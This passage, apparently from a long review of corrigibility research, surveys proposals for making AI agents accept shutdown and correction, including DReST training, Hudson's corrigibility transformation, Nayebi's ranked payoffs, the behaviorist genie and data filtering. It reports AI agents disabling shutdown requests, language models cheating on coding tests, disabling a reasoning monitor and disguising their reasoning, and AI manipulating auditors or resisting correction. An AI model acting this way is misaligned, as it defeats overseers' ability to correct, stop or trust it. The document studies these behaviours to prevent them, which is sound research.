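Here p(l) is the probability that a run has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. With two possible lengths, an agent that makes each equally likely scores 1. An agent that chooses one length 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0.

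An agent could score well on Neutrality by moving at random, so the second measure, Usefulness, compares the coins it collects in a run of a given length with the most it could have collected in that time. Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. To score well on both measures, the agent must press the button about half the time and collect as many coins as possible in either case. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with a reward function called DReST, which discounts the reward for repeating the same run length. The agents reached near-optimal scores on both measures.

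This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce the behaviour in simple worlds, but it doesn't show that a more capable agent would treat a real shutdown as just another run length. Thorstad also argues that the design reduces performance too much, because longer runs are often worth having.

A different problem, according to Hudson, is that the rule treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose an order to stop has a one in a thousand chance of failing. When the agent considers long runs, it looks only at cases where the order fails, so it could plan its last actions around continuing to work. If Hudson is right, the rule deals with conditions 2 and 3 but does not fully secure condition 1.

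Condition 4 is also unresolved. The agent has no reason to stop its successors from obeying shutdown commands, but it might build one that ignores them because that is less work. Thornley replies that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it had done, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's transformation turns almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates, including shutdown. Hudson illustrates it with an agent that earns a reward for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button reduces the reward by 1, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

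Without any added rule or reward, the agent takes the direct route and ignores any shutdown request. If the designer forbids it to refuse, the direct route is worth only 5, so the agent takes the detour, presses the button that disables the requests and scores 9. If the designer rewards it for every shutdown it accepts, it may cross the tile repeatedly to trigger one. The designer could also penalise it for pressing the button, but in a more complex environment nobody can list every way of blocking a signal.

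The transformation removes these incentives in four steps:

1. The agent's reward for an action becomes the total future payoff that the action is predicted to earn under the original goal. The agent considers only this immediate reward. This step isn't enough by itself, because the predictions still favour actions that keep the agent running.
2. The designer gives the agent a free option to refuse any update. It then has no reason to pay for a detour or any other way of blocking updates.
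3. The reward for each action becomes the payoff it would earn if the agent refused updates, whether or not the agent does refuse them.
4. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

With a bonus of 1, the agent's options in the example compare as follows:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
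| Go direct and accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Disable requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and shuts down if the tile triggers a request. It correctly predicts that shutting down is still a loss by the standard of the original goal, but it accepts the request anyway, which makes this a clear case of deference.

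To calculate these rewards, the agent has to predict how its task would go if nobody could change its goal. When the task involves people, the agent has to predict how they would behave, but not what they want or why they might send an update. It only needs to recognise the channel through which updates arrive.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that it performs as well as the original goal until someone sends an update. An extension covers condition 4 by penalising the agent for creating other agents that don't accept updates. The designer must therefore know in advance which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to future work and suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

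The agent also receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so tampering with its goal would come too late to raise that reward. People can also override an action partway through without giving the agent a reason to choose differently. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, a goal can have this last property only if it rewards the choice itself, regardless of what the choice leads to.

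The transformation still shares a weakness with indifference. It discourages the agent from blocking updates only if blocking them lowers its reward, so Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the channel lower the reward at least slightly. The reward also ranks actions as though the agent could refuse every update, so it treats any reward given up to repair a broken channel as wasted.

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, one kind of tile sent shutdown requests through the proper channel and another sent them through an improper one. The agent was supposed to disable only the improper kind. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, but agents trained by standard methods almost never did, even when they were rewarded for accepting updates or had a built-in rule that made them accept.

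In the second world, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, whether ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed agent came closest to picking fruit as though the updates did not exist. Agents that received a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well overall, but they often passed over a ripe fruit beside them to reach a supervised one and get updated.

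A third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could output any code. When Hudson set passing the tests as the goal and told the models that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

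The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts. This is what the transformation is meant to do: leave a bad goal in place but remove the reason to hide from the people who could correct it. Because Hudson changed only the prompt, the result shows that these models can follow a description of such a goal, but not whether training would give them one that lasts. Hudson expects training to work better but has not yet tested it on language models.

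### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, begins *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Nayebi proves that no single reward function meets all five conditions in every environment where such an agent can shut down for a reward of zero, rewrite its own rewards to something higher, and cause disasters that its reward function scores as slightly positive. The result doesn't apply to Hudson's goals because they ignore future rewards altogether.

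Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate payoffs, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
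4. **Caution.** It loses points if its action changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** It gets the ordinary payoff for its work, which has an upper and a lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five payoffs, with weights far enough apart that a lower-ranked payoff can't outweigh deference. Suppose the task payoff ranges from −1 to 1, any harmful change lowers the caution payoff by a full point, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting instead of acting then adds 14 points to the total, while truthfulness, caution and the task together can change it by at most 13, so the agent waits however valuable it thinks its plan is.

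Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent in a single round meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5. The proof shows that the agent will ask for approval, and the rules of the game ensure that it shuts down if the human then says "off". To meet condition 4 in longer games, Nayebi requires any new agent to inherit the same five payoffs.

The deference payoff depends only on the agent's own move, so the agent doesn't need a model of the human. It would wait even for an operator whose answers were no better than a coin toss. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an agent that expected its plan to do good would do better to bypass that operator.

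However, waiting for a bad decision-maker may not do anyone much good. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume that she is vigilant, meaning that she switches the machine off whenever her information suggests that its plan is worse than shutdown. He also assumes that an immediate shutdown would not be harmful on average. If she is not vigilant, the machine still defers to her, since it doesn't need a theory of the human to do so, but it may not help her.

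Nayebi's agent has even less reason to repair a broken switch than an indifferent agent would. The second payoff penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement, so the agent loses points if it chooses on its own to repair a broken switch that would otherwise stay broken. The likely defence is that people should look after the switch themselves, as they do with fire alarms, which is sensible as long as they can tell when it is broken.

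Real systems would have to learn these payoffs, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure in a single round grows no faster than the combined error in payoffs and planning. With the weights above, if the combined error is 0.03, that chance is at most 7%.

The guarantee for longer games is much more restrictive because it requires the gaps between the weights to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. By the paper's definitions, the smallest gap is less than the weight on caution, while the possible later gain is at least 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the value of a reward one round away relative to the same reward now. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below one ninth. This limits the proof to agents that barely look ahead, similar to Hudson's, and excludes the kind people would want to run a long project.

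An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to measure each payoff in a language model. It proposed measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to a token that ends its output. The published version is more cautious and says the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

Nayebi also asks what people could verify if an attacker had rewritten the agent. He proves that no program can always determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer it for every program. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it, does something catastrophic if it finishes, and otherwise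 does nothing. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program would finish, which Turing showed is impossible.

This result applies to agents in general, including those built to learn human preferences, but it doesn't prevent a designer from proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that if the check only needs to cover a limited number of steps, an auditor can efficiently test whether the agent is safe over that period without seeing its weights or its users' data.

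## Position three: keep models of human minds out of the machine

A machine that obeys a signal can still learn a lot about the person who sends it. Nayebi's agent doesn't need a theory of its operator to wait for her approval, but it may have one anyway and could use it to predict which plans she will approve without checking them closely. A more restrictive approach is to keep detailed knowledge of human minds out of the machine, so that it would struggle to second-guess her orders or steer her.

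Keeping models of human minds out of a machine doesn't give it a reason to obey, so supporters of this approach still need something like a stop signal. They hope the machine will be easier for people to check and will do less damage when other safeguards fail.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed what Arbital calls a behaviorist genie. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie is not allowed to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits. For example, the designers of the database agent might let it record how often its operator calls a halt, but not reconstruct what she believes about last night's backup. Yudkowsky hopes that such an AI could still be extremely good at understanding materials and technology,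 and that this would be enough to achieve some very important things.

The proposal has five aims:

- The AI does not create a simulated person who can suffer when it models humans.
- Its other internal processes do not create one either.
- It does not manipulate its programmers.
- It does not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, since an accurate model of a cleverer mind might give that mind influence over the AI.
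- It finds it somewhat harder to improve itself.

To avoid creating simulated people, designers would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that reliably identifies computations that are not people. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and every subprogram it might run, and still pass enough computations for the AI to function.

Designers would also need to know whenever the AI was trying to model a human, even indirectly. Suppose the database agent is forecasting how busy the servers will be at nine o'clock. That depends on when customers get up, what they want to buy and how patient they are. The designers would have to decide whether a rule against modelling minds allows that forecast. The AI would also have to keep the rule when it modifies itself.

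Yudkowsky considers an exception for the programmers. The AI could have a better model of some of their intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough to manipulate them. It may be hard to limit the model in this way, because knowing what people intend is a large part of knowing how to persuade them.

There are two broad designs for such a system. In one, the AI recognises when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. In the other, the AI runs a known algorithm, does not improve itself and needs human approval for each new subject it studies. Its monitors could decline to approve psychology, but they would have to check every request by hand if, every second, the AI tried to study another subject involving people.

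An unsigned comment below the Arbital entry raises two objections. The first is that people are unlikely to give up so much effectiveness for safety unless they are extremely well coordinated. The second is that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. The second objection is a good argument against relying only on the AI's ignorance of people. It is weaker if that ignorance is a second safeguard, since a second safeguard is meant to protect against faults that nobody has found.

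### Why a model of people can be a liability

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. They distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving something after a quick look. An AI that models people usually learns from those procedures, so it learns only a stand-in for what people want.

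Their main concern is that modeling humans makes audits less independent. They imagine engineers who use an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first test it on data from invented cities, and it produces designs that look sensible, with arguments and measurements to support them. If the AGI has no model of people, designs that look good to the engineers are fairly strong evidence that it designs well. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have produced designs that suit the auditors better than the passengers.

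Suppose half of the designs an AGI might produce are good, and 90% of the good ones pass the audit. If the AGI doesn't know what impresses auditors, perhaps 10% of its bad designs also pass, so a design that passes is 90% likely to be good. If the AGI does know, and 80% of its bad designs pass, that probability falls to 53%, even though the auditors are just as careful.

Removing the human model doesn't completely solve the problem. When a design fails an audit, the engineers will probably adjust the AGI and try again, and after enough attempts they may end up with a system whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people run an audit, whereas an AGI that models its auditors can tailor every design to them.

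This argument matters for deference because people base their orders on what they can see. The database agent might halt every time its operator types "stop", but that gives her little control if its progress reports always make a failing migration look healthy, because she won't know to type it.

Kumar and Garrabrant next argue that programmers may implement even a correct theory of safe AI badly. If they accidentally reverse the sign of the goal, the machine minimises what it should maximise. A machine meant to solve puzzles then avoids solving them, while one meant to satisfy people works to frustrate them. If an AI that cares about human values has poor security, outsiders could also extract concessions from it by threatening to harm people.

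A bug could also turn an AI towards manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model of humans can predict its overseers' mistakes, which makes it much easier to hide its activity or talk its way past them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe modelling people and manipulating them as close together in the space of possible designs, so a small error in a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

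On bugs, Kumar and Garrabrant argue only that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, not that they make accidents more frequent. A machine that knows nothing about people could easily hurt them by mistake, for instance by designing a transit system with platforms that passengers can't reach.

Kumar and Garrabrant's last two arguments depend on the AI simulating something like a person. One concerns "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating a simulated person. A behaviorist genie must avoid creating such people. The other concerns unexpected agents. To predict a goal-directed reasoner's behavior, an AI may search through many candidate processes, some of which may themselves be goal-directed reasoners with aims nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

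These two arguments apply mainly to simulations and barely to simpler models of humans, since a record that an operator is right 90% of the time can't suffer or form plans. The argument about audits applies to many more kinds of model, because a simple statistical model of what people approve of is enough to help an AI exploit their approval.

### What a machine without such models could do

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to put an AI without human models to good use. Such an AI might excel at proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, but someone would still have to use those abilities to bring about a better future. People, alone or with help from other systems that don't model humans, would have to restate useful tasks so that the tasks didn't depend on humans.

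Restating a task in this way is difficult because explicit goals usually leave out something people care about. This is one reason researchers turned to value learning, since a machine that can infer what someone means doesn't need a complete specification. Modelling or copying human thought may also be the best way to do many jobs.

Information about people can also leak into the machine through its task. A transit system serves passengers, so it is hard to describe a transit problem without describing them. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them, especially puzzles based on practical problems.

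Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their arguments are decisive. They conclude that designers should either make human models very good or avoid them completely, and that a project should make this choice early. They recommend more practical research on systems that don't model people, and count Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents among the few existing examples.

### The task or the feedback

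In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more optimistic about overseeing AI. Shah proposed rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no matter. He argued that an AI's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. An AI that designs advertisements needs to understand people, while one that solves physics problems doesn't, even if humans train it.

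They tested this claim on iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. In this method, human experts work with AI helpers to break hard problems into easier ones, and developers train a new AI to reproduce what the group can do. The new AI then helps the experts in the next round. Shah thought it could produce a highly capable physics system that knew little about humans.

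Garrabrant replied that the humans in such a scheme also supervise how the AI reaches its answers, and that this supervision brings much of the richness of human judgment into the system even when the task does not. Shah agreed. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, he said, since a computer can check whether a predicted particle track matches the measured one. But feedback on process reveals how people think, because a person marks one line of reasoning as sensible and another as suspicious. The exception would be if there were a correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on humans, which Shah doubted.

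Shah guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up. In a sales system it might add only 1%, because the task already requires so much human information. He had begun with a stronger claim about the task and said the discussion had changed his mind.

This position faces a dilemma about feedback. If people give feedback on the AI's reasoning, they can correct bad reasoning before it produces a bad result, but they also teach the AI about themselves. If they judge only results, the AI has to find its own way of reasoning, perhaps through something like an evolutionary search, and people may not understand what it finds. Garrabrant regarded the two risks as different in kind and was unsure which was greater.

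He also gave a reason for avoiding human models that is not in *Thoughts on Human Models*. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If he was right, a ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, though it would also prohibit much harmless modelling.

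Shah was more hopeful that oversight could tell the two apart. He also worried that as a science-only system became more capable, it might, if it had goals, seek more resources, start learning about the outside world and quickly learn enough about humans to deceive them. Garrabrant agreed that the restriction couldn't last forever. He saw such a system as a temporary tool for developing technology that would make a safer approach possible.

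Garrabrant and Shah agreed that an AI limited to science and engineering would probably not be enough to solve the wider problem. Garrabrant still wanted people to investigate it because he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives. Shah thought using human feedback was far more likely to work and wouldn't put resources into research on avoiding human models. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. They still disagreed, largely about how well people will be able to oversee an AI that understands them.

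### How language models learn about minds

Some systems already come close to meeting the restriction. AlphaFold, which Shah gave as an example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a program can learn Go by playing against itself. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training more general systems in computer-generated worlds, where they would be less likely to pick up models of humans than systems trained on human text and video. But the best-known general-purpose systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text.

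In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) examined how much models learn about belief from this text. They gave 41 openly available language models a version of a standard psychological test. In each story, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it. The first character either sees the move or doesn't. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers measured which location the model assigned a higher probability. A reader who keeps track of John's beliefs will expect him to look in the old place if he missed the move.

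Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best answered 74.5% of the items correctly, compared with 82.7% for human participants and 50% for guessing. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher. One of the best performers was a base model, trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same stories to test models at different stages of training. The ability appeared late, and only in models that were large enough and trained on enough text. Models of similar size trained on about a tenth as much text performed no better than chance. Larger models generally learned to report basic facts about a scene, such as where an object was, before they could handle beliefs about it.

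The ability was also fragile. The word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character had seen the object move. Rivière and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models understand minds robustly, and the models they tested are small by current standards. But the ability appeared late and required a lot of text, which suggests that it comes from patterns spread across ordinary writing rather than from a limited set of documents about psychology.

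### Can developers filter the knowledge out?

The most direct test of this position would be to remove text about minds from the training data and see what a model still learns. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests a related experiment to find which kinds of training text improve a model's reasoning about mental states. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to filter technical subjects out of training data.

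In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. They took keywords from 24,453 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the more specialised data for the final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

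The filtered models scored at about chance when judging answers to questions on these topics one at a time, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still did worse on these topics than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers had added after the main training failed more than ten times sooner under this kind of training.

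The filter stopped working when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could make good use of a passage that contained the answer. This is a serious problem for a filter on knowledge of minds, because a machine that works with people keeps receiving information about them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their knowledge of biology declined slightly.

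Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on advanced AI. The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the researchers could train them to refuse medical questions. If that carried over to psychology, an AI might recognise that a question was about someone's mind without knowing enough to answer it. A behaviorist genie would need that ability in order to send such questions to an approved model.

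There are good reasons to doubt that filtering would work for reasoning about beliefs. A keyword filter would miss the sentence about John and the book because it contains no psychological vocabulary. A filter that removed every passage where someone acts on a belief would take out most fiction and history and much of the news. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Reasoning about beliefs is an ability rather than a tendency, but it doesn't seem to come from a small share of documents either.

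Small amounts of leftover text can also matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Their results show that a good filter can still work despite some errors when the subject is medicine. Filtering would leave far more traces of human psychology in ordinary writing, however.

Filters that look at content might also miss traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, although the data never mentions them. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters,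 so the effect may not be a problem for a model's main training. The effect also concerns a preference, and knowledge of minds might not pass between models in the same way.

Filtering out knowledge of minds would also do much more damage to a model's other abilities. A filter aimed at biology slightly reduces a model's knowledge of medicine, but knowledge of minds overlaps with much of what makes a language model useful, including its ability to write for a reader or follow a conversation. Developers could instead filter out narrower subjects, such as manuals on persuasion or accounts of how AI companies monitor their models. This resembles the filtering that has already worked, and it would move a model down Shah's scale without taking it to zero. The model would begin with little specialised knowledge of how to influence its overseers, but it could still learn about them from their messages.

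## Position four: the machine should see itself as a flawed tool

Supporters of the fourth position accept that an AI will learn about the people it works with, and they focus on what it believes about itself. They want it to see its goals and calculations as the work of fallible builders, which would give it a reason to let people check and change them.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

People who build an AI assume that it is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in it, and that it shouldn't do anything drastic or strange without asking. Yudkowsky's "hard problem of corrigibility", as Arbital sets it out, is to build an agent that sees itself this way. If it calculates that some action would be extraordinarily valuable, it should doubt the calculation and check with its programmers. It should be just as suspicious of its own prediction of what they would say.

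Being uncertain about its payoff function isn't enough to make an agent see itself as flawed. In the simplest design, the agent averages over the possible payoff functions and takes the action with the highest average payoff. Suppose the designers add a formula that makes the right payoff depend on facts about the programmers. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would then take the programmers apart, molecule by molecule, learn everything the formula counted as relevant, and carry on without them. This is an extreme case of fully updated deference, in which an AI that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it can. The formula might be wrong, and the agent would have destroyed the people who could have pointed that out.

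A commenter on the Arbital entry asks whether a very pessimistic agent would be safer. If the agent thought that most payoff functions favoured a tiny range of outcomes and scored everything else at minus a billion, it might take only very small steps. Its caution would last only until it thought it had learned enough.

Yudkowsky therefore wants a kind of doubt that the agent does not average over. He compares it to humility or philosophical uncertainty and concedes that it is hard to formalise. The problem is attractive because it may have a simple core. A description of everything humans value would be long and specific to humans, but the advice that an unfinished machine should let its makers watch and fix it might be the same if aliens were building the AI or if one AI were building another. An AI could even train itself this way, by imagining itself as the error-prone builder of a lesser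 AI, asking how it would want that AI to behave, and applying the answer to itself.

Yudkowsky would treat this general attitude as a second line of defence, behind specific safeguards such as a suspend button and conservative planning. Unless people can write down the underlying principle and check it, they have to trust something the AI picked up in training. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than humans might apply the same principle in unforeseen ways once it was more intelligent.

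### Is this a simulation of the programmers?

Arbital describes an agent that reasons about itself as if from the programmers' point of view, which it can do without simulating them. To see itself as a flawed tool, the database agent needs to know that people built it, that they may have made mistakes, and that they kept a way to stop it. It doesn't need to work out what its operator can see on her screen or what she believes about last night's backup, as it would if it were simulating her. All of this would still be true if the agent couldn't understand what its makers wanted.

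Seeing itself as flawed also gives the agent a reason to distrust any simulation it does run. The database agent may predict that a better-informed operator would say "carry on". If it distrusts its own reasoning, it has to distrust this prediction too, because that reasoning produced it.

*Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) describes such an agent as reproducing the conclusions of its operators' reasoning about it. The post adds that acting this way may be enough, even if the agent doesn't think this way. In its example, an agent inspects its own code and finds a part that would make it fill the universe with paperclips, so it repairs the code or shuts itself down. It does the same if the code would make it create a utopia of thriving civilisations, because nobody asked for that either. The agent doesn't have to work out which outcome its operators would prefer. *Corrigibility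 = Tool-ness?* interprets Yudkowsky's idea even less psychologically, saying that a thing is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool. Its main example is a screwdriver, which has no model of anyone.

Yudkowsky's version still needs some model of people. His candidate principle refers to an outside force that can correct the agent's errors "if not manipulated or disassembled". To apply it, the agent must identify its programmers, recognise a correction, and distinguish a correction they chose freely from one it talked them into. This would require some idea of how people make decisions, though little knowledge of what the programmers want.

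### Turner's outside view

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, interprets much of corrigibility as justified distrust of one's own reasoning. He imagines the leader of a country who becomes convinced that she could help more people if she set all the rules, and as far as she can tell, helping them really is her motive. But this kind of reasoning has led to terrible things in the past, so she shouldn't act on it, even though it feels right. Turner calls this taking the outside view, which means judging a conclusion by how often that kind of reasoning has been correct.

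An AI could in principle measure how often its own reasoning is right. In Turner's example, an AI personal assistant is about to wipe its boss's computer because it is certain that the boss wants this. It first simulates its own reasoning with many imaginary bosses whose real wishes it has specified, so it can check its conclusions. Suppose it runs 1,000 simulations, and in 200 of them it concludes with 95% confidence that the boss wants the computer wiped. If only 60 of those 200 bosses do, then this conclusion is right just 30% of the time despite the 95% confidence, and the assistant should leave the computer alone.

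This makes the idea of distrusting one's own calculations precise, but it requires a detailed model of humans. The assistant has to invent bosses with different wishes and degrees of rationality, and predict how each would behave. If its real boss is unlike any of them, its measured record could be badly misleading. Turner acknowledges related difficulties, including how the assistant would decide which simulated situations resemble the real one. He presents the idea as a description of corrigible reasoning and doubts that anyone could program it directly.

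Turner's assistant also doesn't fully defer. It would overrule its boss if its record showed that it was right 99% of the time. Turner intends this, as he wants an AI to override a correction only if it really knows better. The kind of agent Yudkowsky describes would doubt the 99% figure too and raise it with its programmers.

### Correcting a roughly corrigible agent

Nobody is likely to instil any of these attitudes perfectly on the first attempt, but Paul Christiano argued in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, that a rough version would be good enough. He starts with an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the agent itself. It turns off when she presses the button because that is what she prefers. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about its goal from the press, and nobody has to balance its payoffs.

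This agent needs a model of its overseer, but Christiano thinks a crude one is enough. An agent doesn't need to understand people deeply to predict that someone who presses "off" wants it to turn off, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He expects such predictions to improve as agents become more intelligent.

Christiano is less confident about an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If the agent gets the values slightly wrong, it and its overseer become adversaries. He makes the same criticism of assistance games, since what a robot infers about a person's values will probably differ slightly from what she would conclude on reflection.

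A roughly corrigible agent should get better over time. Even if it has only an approximate idea of its overseer's preferences, it can tell that she would prefer a more accurate one, so it helps her correct its mistakes. When it builds a successor, it tries to pass on her actual preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a "broad basin of attraction". He compares successive AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm.

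Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how far people must be able to check the principle. He expects AIs to learn corrigibility from humans who supervise the steps of their reasoning. Corrigibility would then shape how the AIs think, rather than being an explicit rule that a cleverer AI might reinterpret. He put the odds at about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that helps them analyse AI systems. He conceded that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection if the learning process is unreliable.

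Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, relied on the basin metaphor in a 2024 proposal, but in 2025 he wrote that it hides a serious difficulty. Two AIs can be similar in how corrigible they are but very different in how they work, so making a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible may take more than the small adjustment the metaphor suggests. Suppose neural networks can come close to full corrigibility but never reach it. Developers could notice the remaining flaws, but to remove them they would have to build an almost entirely new kind of AI, and a change that large could put the new AI outside the basin.

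Harms also expects the signs of a problem to disappear before the problem does. A mechanic who stops an engine from grinding can drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone. With a very powerful AI, the equivalent test could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Unless developers have a good theory of how minds work, they may train away the visible signs of incorrigibility and leave the cause. An agent that wants to be corrigible can help by reporting its own faults, but only those it can detect.

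### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target for an advanced AI, although he considers it wiser not to build one until people know more about alignment. He proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) develops this proposal into a research plan for the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

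Harms first described a corrigible agent as one that cautiously regards itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws. He later sharpened the definition and dropped the flawed tool, because he thought it focused too much on how the agent thinks and too little on what it wants. In the new definition, the agent's goal is to empower the principal to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions. The agent must keep doing this even when it is damaged or mistaken, and Harms expects this requirement to recover most of what was useful in the attitude Yudkowsky described.

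Harms wants corrigibility to be the agent's only goal because any other goal would compete with it. An agent that wants both to be corrigible and to make paperclips has to choose between spending its next hour making paperclips and looking for its own faults. It may also find that being less corrigible would let it make more paperclips. Harms has the same worry about rules for deployed models that balance corrigibility against other aims.

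Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes the opposite approach and adds corrigibility to an existing goal. The transformed agent accepts updates, but it has no reason to search for its own faults or to repair a broken update channel. Harms considers both behaviors part of corrigibility, while Hudson's conditions don't require the agent to search for its faults.

In Harms's account, the agent obeys because of its goal. If the principal tells the agent to draw cats, the agent treats the order as correcting its mistake of not drawing cats. Ignoring even one order would weaken the principal's power to correct the agent by speaking.

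Potham and Harms illustrate the behaviour they want with dozens of short cases for training models. In one, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. Someone may have left it open on purpose, but spoiled food can't be restored and anyone can open the door again, so the agent closes it and tells the principal. In another, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure because the agent pursued something other than the principal's control. They also fail an agent that buys its principal's favourite foods without asking. They coined the word "anapartistic" to use in training because language models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing different people's interests.

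The shopping case follows from a rule Harms states elsewhere: even an agent that knows what its principal wants deep down should not pursue it unless she directs it to. In his example, Harms wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. The AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. A value learner that was sure of his wish would have a reason to act on it.

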